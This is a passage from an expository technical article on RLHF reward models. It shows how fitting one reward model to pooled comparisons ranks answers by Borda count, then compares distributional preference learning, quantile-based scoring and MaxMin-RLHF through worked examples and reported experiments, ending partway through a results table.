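# Distributional and personalized reward models as alternatives to a single aggregate target

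## How a single reward model settles disagreement

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Companies that build language models use these scores to train their systems toward answers that people like. In the standard method, the developer pools judgements from many people, who do not all agree, and fits one reward model to the combined data. This produces an aggregate target, a single scoring of answers that replaces many differing preferences. Distributional and personalized reward models try to avoid using a single target. Some learn a spread of scores for each answer, some keep several reward models, and others fit a reward to each person. An exact result describes how a single reward model handles disagreement, which makes it easier to see what these methods change.

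### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe stage by stage in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and on example answers that people wrote. People called annotators then produce training data by comparing answers. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer.

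To turn those marks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the chance that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$, for prompt $x$, to be a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the function $r$ under which the recorded choices are most probable. With $n$ comparisons, where $y_i^{+}$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_i^{-}$ the other one, this amounts to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss:

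$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change its result. The unit of the scale comes from how consistently the recorded choices favor one option over another. The formula has no separate term for how much anyone cares about the outcome.

The last stage trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The aim is a high expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

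$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is included because reward models are imperfect, and training on the score alone can produce answers that score well but aren't good. If the policy can take any form, the best one gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. When $\tau$ is small, a modest gap in reward makes the policy almost certain to give the higher-scoring answer. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a flaw in how the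 reward model combines people's judgements can look minor when the model is fitted and grow large in the trained policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses this closed form to fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Everything that follows applies to DPO too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one and provides no theory of whose preferences count.

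### What people prefer, and what to output

The loss includes a prompt, two answers and a choice, but not the identity of the annotator who made the choice. For any one pair of answers, the data therefore looks the same whether everybody errs one time in five or one person in five sincerely disagrees.

When annotators disagree because some of them are mistaken, pooling their judgments is the right thing to do. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The question is who the president of South Africa is, and one answer names Jacob Zuma while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa. The correct answer is the same for every annotator, so choosing the wrong name is a mistake, and independent mistakes of this kind average out over many annotators. This works even if some annotators are less careful than others. Several of the models that Liu and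 colleagues review assign each annotator a reliability, a number that multiplies the difference in a shared reward between the two answers. As long as that number is positive, careless annotators add noise but are still more likely to choose the better answer, so the pooled judgments favor it too.

When people sincerely disagree, a developer can measure their preferences more accurately by collecting more comparisons from a better sample. But even a perfect record of everyone's preferences doesn't determine what the system should output. That requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's preferences into one decision, such as an average or a vote.

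*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue wins a majority vote against each rival, three to two. But if each colour gets one point every time a person ranks it above another, red wins with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green. The rankings are fully known, so asking the five people again would not settle which rule to use.

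Liu and colleagues describe the same choice in statistical terms. They see the hard part as deciding what to estimate: an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personalized utility or some robust aggregate. Standard RLHF skips this decision because its basic preference model assumes that all annotators share one underlying mechanism.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, named the general problem "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model. The obvious example is the annotator's identity. The annotator's instructions are also hidden context if a developer merges comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness and drops the label. So are lapses of attention and facts available to the annotator but not to the reward model. Formally, a person's utility $u(a,z)$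 depends on the answer $a$ and a hidden variable $z$, while the fitted reward depends only on $a$.

### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it is preferred to another answer drawn from the comparison set. The points in the colour example are Borda counts in whole numbers.

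The proof is short, and the version in the survey by Halpern and colleagues needs only one derivative. Fix a prompt. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the compared answers come, and $P(y \succ z)$ the share of the population that prefers $y$ to $z$, with an answer tied against itself. Give every answer its own free score. With unlimited data the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

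and its derivative with respect to the score of a single answer $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

At the minimum $r^{*}$ this is zero, so

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r^{*}(y)-r^{*}(z))\big]$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r^{*}(y)$ for every answer, so one answer has a higher Borda count than another exactly when it has a higher score.

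The mathematics is much older than language models. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, developed what is now called the Bradley–Terry model to rate chess players who had not all played each other equally often. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo also proved that when everyone has played everyone equally often, the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their total scores, which are Borda counts with games in place of votes. Lester Ford rediscovered this in 1957. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, connected the result to voting, in a form that Halpern and colleagues consider the closest to their own.

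Glickman's history includes a 1963 result by Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber. They showed that, among models where a player's chance of winning depends on the difference in strength between players, only the logistic model always ranks players by their total score. The voting rule inside RLHF is therefore a by-product of the logistic curve, which nobody picked for its merits as a voting rule.

The theorem also assumes that the true population shares are known for every pair, that each answer's score can be set independently, and that the loss is minimized at finite scores. The last assumption fails if, for example, everyone prefers one answer to all the others, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores. Real reward models have to score answers they have never seen, using shared parameters, and the guarantee can then fail. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*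 (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studied rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. Such a reward cannot reproduce the Borda count in general, and it can even rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less.

The way comparisons are labelled also affects which answer wins. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice. The fitted model then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the colour example, keeping only the majority's choice changes the winner from red to blue.

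Borda rewards answers that do tolerably well against all the others, and Halpern and colleagues describe its winner as a compromise to which no group strongly objects. But the outcome depends on which answers are being compared. Without green, which none of the five people ranks first, blue beats red. Language models generate many near-copies of the same answer, so the comparison set depends partly on chance in sampling. Voters can also gain by misreporting their rankings. If the three people who favour blue falsely put red last, blue wins with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4.

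Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, given a mild condition on the shape of that distribution. Ordinary noise in judgement can meet these conditions, but disagreement between groups usually does not, because some answers divide people and others do not.

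The two rankings can differ even when the majority and the average favor the same answer. In a counterexample from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value the first answer at 10, and the rest value it at 0. 90% of people value the second at 3, and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values the third at 2. The first answer has the highest average, at 6 compared with 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. The second has the highest Borda count because 90% of people prefer it to the third.

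### Three answers and two groups

A simpler population is enough to compare methods. One prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. 80% of people value them at 3, 2 and 1, and the other 20% value them at 0, 2 and 10. Each person always picks the answer they value more. The 80% prefer A to B and B to C, and the 20% have the opposite order, so every pairwise vote splits 80 to 20.

| Answer | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Borda count | Fitted reward | Average value |
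|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 2.4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | −0.97 | 2.8 |

The single reward model ranks A first and C last, although C has the highest average value of the three. If all pairs are equally frequent, the fitted rewards (centred on zero) imply that 73% of people prefer A to B and 87% prefer A to C, but the true share is 80% in both cases. The fit gets the mean of the two shares right, which is all the first-order condition requires.

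No set of scores reproduces these votes, so better fitting would not help. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, then 94% must prefer A to C. Dong and colleagues study this kind of misfit in general. It is worst when pooled majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

Policy training then shifts outputs toward the top-ranked answer, more strongly at lower $\tau$. If the starting model outputs each answer with probability one third, then at $\tau = 1$ the trained policy outputs A 66% of the time, B 25% and C 9%. At $\tau = 0.2$ it outputs A more than 99% of the time. "Compromise" describes this result poorly, because one person in five ranks A last and gets nothing from it.

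The theorem accounts for the gap between A and C, because people's deviations from the average differ greatly across answers. Everyone values B the same, while values for C are 1.8 below the average in the large group and 7.2 above it in the small one. The comparisons also don't record the 10. Replacing it with 3 would leave every comparison unchanged but give A the highest average, which is one way to see why anonymous comparisons cannot in general reveal the average. The average may still be the wrong rule, since it assumes that a point of value means the same for everyone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

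Their example has the same structure. A company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most customers, but low-income students may miss out on money for college.

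Nobody at that company decided that small gains for many outweigh a large loss for a few. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that every objective for learning from preferences defines a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone meant it to. This is slightly too strong, because a developer could stop after estimating the pairwise shares, without yet choosing between the people they describe. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda and Copeland rules both work from those same shares. Somebody still has to pick a rule before the system can respond to a prompt.

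When people disagree, the developer of a single reward model chooses between their preferences in the fitting step, usually without realizing it, by pooling the labels and using a logistic loss. By then, the developer has already decided whom to ask and which answers to compare. Methods that preserve the disagreement move this choice or divide it up, and some may only postpone it until the system has to produce an output. The question for each method is therefore who makes the choice and where.

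## Distributional preference learning: a spread of scores for each answer

A single score cannot show that some people love an answer and others hate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model is trained on the usual anonymous comparisons but gives each answer a probability distribution over scores. A narrow distribution means that people would value the answer about equally, while a wide one is a sign of hidden context, such as differences between the people judging.

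The width reflects variation caused by hidden context, which would remain even with unlimited data. It does not measure the uncertainty that comes from having too few comparisons, which shrinks as more are collected.

### Two versions

In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(y)$ for each answer $y$, and treats its score as normally distributed. To predict a comparison, it imagines drawing one score for each answer, independently, and preferring the answer with the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so the loss for one recorded choice of $y^{+}$ over $y^{-}$ is

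$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y^{+})-\mu(y^{-})}{\sqrt{\sigma(y^{+})^2+\sigma(y^{-})^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A Bradley–Terry model can explain a split vote only by moving the two scores closer together. This model can also keep the means apart and widen the spreads.

The categorical version drops the bell shape. It fixes $n$ evenly spaced scores and learns the probability $p_i(y)$ that answer $y$ has the $i$-th of them. The loss adds up the probability of every pair of draws in which the preferred answer comes out ahead:

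$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_i(y^{+})\,p_j(y^{-})\,w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & i>j \\ 1/2 & i=j \\ 0 & i<j \end{cases}$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten scores between 0 and 1. This version can have a peak at each end of the scale, unlike a normal distribution.

Both versions provide a measure of how much hidden context matters across a whole dataset. It adapts the $r^2$ of ordinary regression, the share of variation that the known inputs explain:

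$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_y[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}_y[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}_y[\sigma(y)^2]}$$

The numerator is the variation in average score from one answer to another. The denominator is that plus the average variation within a single answer. An $r^2$ of 1 means that the answer determines the score, and $1-r^2$ is the share of variation due to hidden context. In the three-answer example, the average scores are close together (2.4, 2.0 and 2.8) but people disagree widely about C, so the true $r^2$ is about 0.02 and almost all the variation depends on who is asked.

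### The original experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues began with an artificial case where they knew the true values. The "answers" were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued a number below 0.8 at its face value. From 0.8 upward, half the population valued it at twice that and the other half at zero, so the average was still the face value. The standard reward model followed the Borda count, which falls sharply at 0.8, instead of this average. The distributional models correctly gave narrow spreads below 0.8 and wide ones above it.

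Their larger test used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In one part, annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other, the less harmful one. The researchers pooled the two parts to hide which instruction the annotators had followed. This barely worked at first, because the prompts in the two parts differed so much that a model could infer the instruction. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The experiment therefore tests two conflicting instructions, with many labels from a machine, and relates only indirectly to people with different values.

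| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Pooling lowers $r^2$ in both versions, so the measure detects the missing instruction. The absolute values are less reliable, because on the same helpfulness data one version attributes 11% of the variation to hidden context and the other 37%. The researchers gave the categorical model a small bonus for spreading its probabilities out, to stabilize training, and this may explain part of the gap.

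They then tested whether using the spread could make a reward model safer. They took 187 pairs of one safe and one harmful answer and counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. For the distributional models, they scored answers by the mean and, separately, by the 0.01 quantile, the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons on which a model agrees with the annotators about which answer is more helpful.

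| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored at the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored at the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

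At its 0.01 quantile, the categorical model preferred the harmful answer in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but lost two points in helpfulness accuracy. When scored at the mean, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did, so the improvement came from judging each answer by its worst plausible score, not from learning a spread alone. The researchers only scored existing answers and did not train a policy on the quantile.

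### Later distributional reward models

These were early results, from 2023, on a model with seven billion parameters. The mean-and-variance version has since done badly on harder data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used two datasets in which several annotators had judged every pair. On one, MultiPref, the original method predicted individual annotators' choices with an accuracy of 0.533, barely better than chance, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels reached 0.663. The original method also scored only 0.549 at telling divisive pairs from pairs on which annotators agreed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

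Their own version still learns a mean and a variance, but it trains on graded labels (a tie, a slight preference or a significant one) and lets the two scores in a comparison be correlated. It scored 0.664 for accuracy and 0.615 for detecting disagreement. So a model can learn a spread of scores without losing accuracy, although detecting disagreement remains difficult.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses another source of information, numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and fits 19 quantiles for each quality. The method penalizes errors unevenly. For the 0.05 quantile, it penalizes an estimate that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, which pushes the estimate down until only 5% of ratings lie below it. Dorka then trained two policies, one on the mean reward and one on a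 formula that gives extra weight to low scores. The second, more cautious policy earned about the same mean reward and had higher scores in the bottom quarter of the distribution. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and these measurements, so the result shows that a policy can follow a cautious rule, but not whether people would find fewer answers terrible.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, removed the restriction on the spread's shape. Their model generates a score by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in steps, as image generators do, and 32 such scores form the spread. They compared these spreads with repeated human ratings of the same answers. Where raters nearly agreed about helpfulness, 37.6% of the model's spreads had separate clusters of scores, compared with 63.2% where some raters gave low scores and others high ones. The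 model responds to real disagreement, but it also often produces separate clusters where people hardly differ.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) modifies DPO so that the strength of a preference varies across comparisons, while the underlying reward stays the same. Compared with standard DPO on PRISM, it fit annotators' choices better when every demographic subgroup counted equally, and about as well overall. But because the strength is a positive number that multiplies a shared difference in reward, it can make someone more or less decisive without ever reversing their ranking. The model therefore can't represent the 20% in the three-answer example, who rank C first.

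### Choosing a quantile is choosing between people

Scoring an answer at a low quantile sounds like prudence, a way of avoiding risk. When the spread represents different people, it is also an aggregation rule. Suppose a distributional model has learned the three-answer example perfectly. The score of each answer then depends on the quantile as follows:

| Answer | Quantile below 0.2 | Between 0.2 and 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
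|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selected | B | A | C |

Any of the answers can win, depending on the quantile used. Choosing a quantile below 0.2 protects whoever likes an answer least and selects B. The middle range, including the median, selects the majority's favorite. Above 0.8, strong approval from one person in five is enough to select C. All three columns use the same people and values, so the data cannot determine which column is right.

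A low quantile doesn't protect any particular group, either. A's score of 0 comes from the small group and C's score of 1 from the large one. If a group makes up less than 1% of the population, its scores may not affect the 0.01 quantile at all, however low they are.

Other ways of penalizing spread have the same effect. Wang and colleagues try subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. In the three-answer example, this selects C if the multiple is below 1/6, A if it is between 1/6 and 1/3, and B if it is higher, as with the 0.4 they use. Dorka's formula averages $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the scores $r$. It selects C at $\lambda = 0.05$, A at $\lambda = 0.2$ and B at $\lambda = 1$. Dorka presents the penalty on divisive answers as an advantage. It is an advantage if the low scores reflect offence or danger, but it would also count against mentioning the Pell Grant if the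 high-income majority disliked it enough.

The assumed shape of the distribution also affects which answer is selected. A normal distribution's median equals its mean, so the mean-and-variance version would select C at the median, even with the correct mean and standard deviation for each answer. A categorical model with the correct probabilities would select A. A developer who selects answers by their median score may therefore favour the minority or the majority, depending on a modelling decision that looks purely technical.

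With a distributional model, the developer chooses whose preferences to favor after fitting the reward model, by setting a number. The developer can change that number without collecting new comparisons or refitting the model. This makes the choice more open, but it doesn't give the people whose preferences are in the distribution any say over the number.

Published tests give little guidance about what the number should be. Wang and colleagues' penalty improved answer selection by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points on standard benchmarks. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that selecting answers by low quantiles gave better answers than selecting by high ones, but it judged the answers by the score from another reward model, which is itself a single aggregate target. These results suggest that caution helps to avoid mistakes, but they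 aren't evidence about which people should give way when people disagree.

### What the spread can't represent

All of this assumed a perfect spread, and there are two reasons to doubt that a developer would have one.

The spread mixes disagreement with error, since both count as hidden context. Suppose everyone would value an answer at 5 if they read it properly, but 2% of annotators misread it and treat it as worthless. A model that captures their judgements puts the answer's 0.01 quantile at 0. It does the same for an answer that really is worthless to 2% of people and worth 5 to the rest. The spread doesn't distinguish the two cases, although the first calls for more careful annotators and the second presents a moral problem.

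How much this matters depends on how common error is. Zhang and colleagues inspected samples of disagreements by hand and found that matters of taste or interpretation, such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, influenced more than 75% of them. Factual errors and similar faults in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in the other dataset. This suggests the spread mostly reflects sincere disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), however, argues that annotations range from stable preferences to responses with no preference behind them, and that the field doesn't yet have tools to tell where a particular annotation falls.

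The other problem is that the loss function in both versions draws the two answers' scores independently, as though a different person judged each, when the same person judges both. In the three-answer example, if scores are drawn independently from the true spreads, A beats C only when both scores come from people in the large group. This happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, whereas the actual share is 0.80.

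Training will therefore move the model away from the true spreads to match the votes, and it can do this in more than one way. The model predicts all three votes exactly if A's value to the 80% rises from 3 to 11, or if A keeps its true values and C's value to the 80% falls from 1 to −1. These two models fit unlimited data equally well, but above the 0.8 quantile the first selects A and the second selects C. A developer who has only comparisons cannot find out which answer the chosen quantile really favors. Siththaranjan and colleagues say it is an open question when their method can estimate the distribution accurately.

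Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, call the missing information "persistent annotator identity". They focus mainly on systems that act in several steps. Suppose each of two steps pleases half the population and annoys the other half. The result is unfair if the same half loses both times, but everyone gets something if the losses alternate. Each step's spread of scores is the same in both cases. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say this is not an issue for a system that produces one output at a time, since the risk of an output depends only on its own spread. That is correct for scoring an answer once its spread is known, but it doesn't help with learning the spread, because each comparison involves two answers and one person.

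Their alternative keeps a set of complete reward functions, each of which scores every answer consistently. On the same test pairs, it ranked the harmful answer higher 17.6% of the time when they averaged the functions and 15.0% when they used the tenth percentile. The categorical model's rate was slightly lower, at 13.4%, so losing track of identity did not visibly worsen the results on this test.

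More information about each answer can also narrow the range of score distributions that fit the votes. Fang and colleagues point out that the mean-and-variance model predicts the same votes if one adds a constant to every mean, or multiplies every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Neither change affects $r^2$ or the ranking at a given quantile, so this ambiguity is milder than the one above. But they also found that the model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry, and that its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests that it had not separated quality from disagreement.

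Their remedy is to record whether each answer clears two fixed thresholds of quality. If 84% of judgements put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, a normal distribution fitted to these judgements has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. With such labels, accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 73.2% to as much as 82.1% for models trained on MultiPref. In these experiments, the labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as a judge. They would be a more convincing record of human disagreement if many people had supplied them.

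### Detection and human inspection

Siththaranjan and colleagues have a reply to much of this. They present detection as the first step, and encourage developers to inspect the answers with the widest spreads before releasing a system. Scoring by a quantile is a further option. For inspection, the spread only has to be roughly right. A person reading a flagged answer can discover that it divided people because of a typing error, and a false alarm wastes little more than the time spent reading it.

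Zhang and colleagues tried this on WildBench, a collection of real user requests for testing language models. They used a distributional model to rank the requests by how divisive their answers were, and read the top 50. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were too vague to have one right answer. The benchmark's automatic judge had preferred the complying answer in all 21. They recommend removing such requests from general tests of ability, because a developer who chose to refuse them consistently would lose points.

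A developer can also let the system abstain. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of cases in which their model was least sure which answer was better, its accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points on one benchmark. They gained far less by penalizing spread, but the comparison favors abstention because it removes the hard cases, which someone still has to handle. If the college-admissions company saw a wide spread, it could learn that its customers disagree about the Pell Grant, and its staff would then have to decide whether the chatbot should mention it.

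## MaxMin-RLHF: several reward models and the worst-off group

A spread of scores shows that people disagree about an answer, but not who holds which view. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts annotators into groups and fits a separate reward model to each. A group is any set of people treated as sharing one reward function. The method then trains a single policy to maximize the lowest reward received by any group.

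### What pooling costs a distinctive group

MaxMin-RLHF starts with a lower bound on how badly a single reward model serves a small, unusual group. In the three-answer example, 80% of people in the pooled data prefer A to B. That is 20 points from the large group, where everyone prefers A, and 80 points from the small group, where no one does. With two groups, each group's distance from the pooled preferences is the distance between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the population.

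For the general case, let $\eta$ be the population share of group $u$. The distance between two groups' preferences is 0 if they choose alike and 1 if they always choose differently. Let $\varepsilon$ be how much farther $u$ is from some reference group than any other group is. With only two groups, this is the distance between them. If $\phi^{*}$ stands for the parameters of the pooled reward model and $\phi_u$ for those of a model fitted to group $u$ alone, then

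$$\|\phi^{*}-\phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon(1-\eta)}{4D}$$

where $D$ limits the size of the features that describe an answer. The reason is that a small change in parameters can change the predicted choices only slightly, so if the choices are far apart, the parameters must be too. Different rewards then lead to different policies, and group $u$ receives less than it would from a policy trained for it alone. The shortfall is at least

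$$\frac{\lambda}{64\,\tau^2 L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2}{D^2}$$

where $\lambda$ and $L$ are constants that depend on the features and the policy. The published theorem omits the two squares, although the preceding step of the proof requires them. Since $\varepsilon$ and $1-\eta$ are never above 1, the corrected bound is weaker, but it still grows as a group becomes smaller or more unusual. In an 80/20 split, the factor $(1-\eta)^2$ is 0.64 for the small group and 0.04 for the large one.

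The bound has limitations. If two small groups share the same unusual tastes, neither is farther from the rest than the other, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound is no use to them. The proof also assumes that one reward model can reproduce the pooled votes, which is impossible in the three-answer example. Chakraborty and colleagues call the theorem an impossibility result, but it compares a shared policy with one made for a single group alone. When groups want different things, every shared policy, including the max-min policy, falls short of that standard for at least one group.

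### Sorting annotators and training the policy

The data has to record which annotator made each comparison, but nobody has to label the groups. The developer chooses how many groups there will be and starts with that many reward models. The fitting procedure is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard method for data in which some labels are missing. It alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best explains all of that annotator's choices together.
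2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons from the annotators assigned to it, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

Suppose an annotator made three choices. One reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the other gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.504 and 0.12, so the annotator joins the first group. Refitting the models changes the probabilities, so some annotators may switch groups. Assignment and refitting repeat until the groups stop changing. Each annotator belongs entirely to one group, even when two models fit their choices almost equally well.

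With a reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$, the max-min objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]\;-\;\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each training step, the developer estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. If another group then has the lowest average, the next update raises that group's reward instead. Each average covers all prompts, so a group can still get low rewards on one subject if its rewards on others are high enough.

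### The original experiments

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write movie reviews. In the simulated population, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A sentiment classifier and a word-length rule supplied the labels. Ordinary RLHF with one reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy produced reviews that were positive and fairly short. This was an easy case because a review can be both positive and short, and each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted.

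The second experiment used Tulu2-7B and gave the two groups conflicting preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following instructions such as to choose the answer that an elementary school child could easily understand, or the one that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Each group had 40 annotators, 30 for training and 10 for testing. With equal numbers from both groups, the procedure sorted every annotator into the correct group after four rounds.

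Chakraborty and colleagues also fitted a single reward model to different mixtures of the two groups, and measured how often it agreed with each:

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Most of the damage comes early. At 2:1, the model is already slightly worse than a coin toss at predicting the minority's choices.

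They then trained policies and had GPT-4 judge how often each group would prefer the result to an answer from the original Tulu2-7B. Each cell gives the win rate for the majority's style, then the minority's, in percent:

| Majority style / minority style | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert | 57.50 / 60.00 | 56.00 / 51.97 | 55.11 / 45.08 |
| Concise / detailed | 54.50 / 56.00 | 53.73 / 54.00 | 53.96 / 45.98 |
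| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.78 / 55.56 | 55.85 / 52.62 | 56.00 / 45.00 |

Max-min raises the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 model without lowering the majority's. But the max-min reward models appear to have been trained on data from an even mix of annotators, so the 1:1 model is the fairer comparison. The minority gains 8 points over that model on one dataset and 2 or 3 on the others. The test had only 50 prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

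It is also odd that one policy beats the original model at being both friendly and unfriendly. The instructions had one version for generating answers and another for choosing between them, so the policy's prompts may have specified which style to produce. If so, the test didn't require a trade-off between the groups.

### Small groups, cost and stability

Separate reward models work less well for small groups, because a small group's model learns from few comparisons. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that max-min brought the two groups' results close to parity only once the minority share reached about 20%. Their method trains one layer of the reward model on everyone's comparisons and keeps only a small final part separate for each group. It still uses the max-min objective and requires the developer to know who belongs to which group.

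They tested both methods on movie reviews and on school mathematics, where the majority wanted short answers, the minority wanted long explanations in the form of guiding questions, and both cared somewhat about correctness. The scores below are the minority's average, from the formulas that generated its preferences:

| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared layer |
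|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
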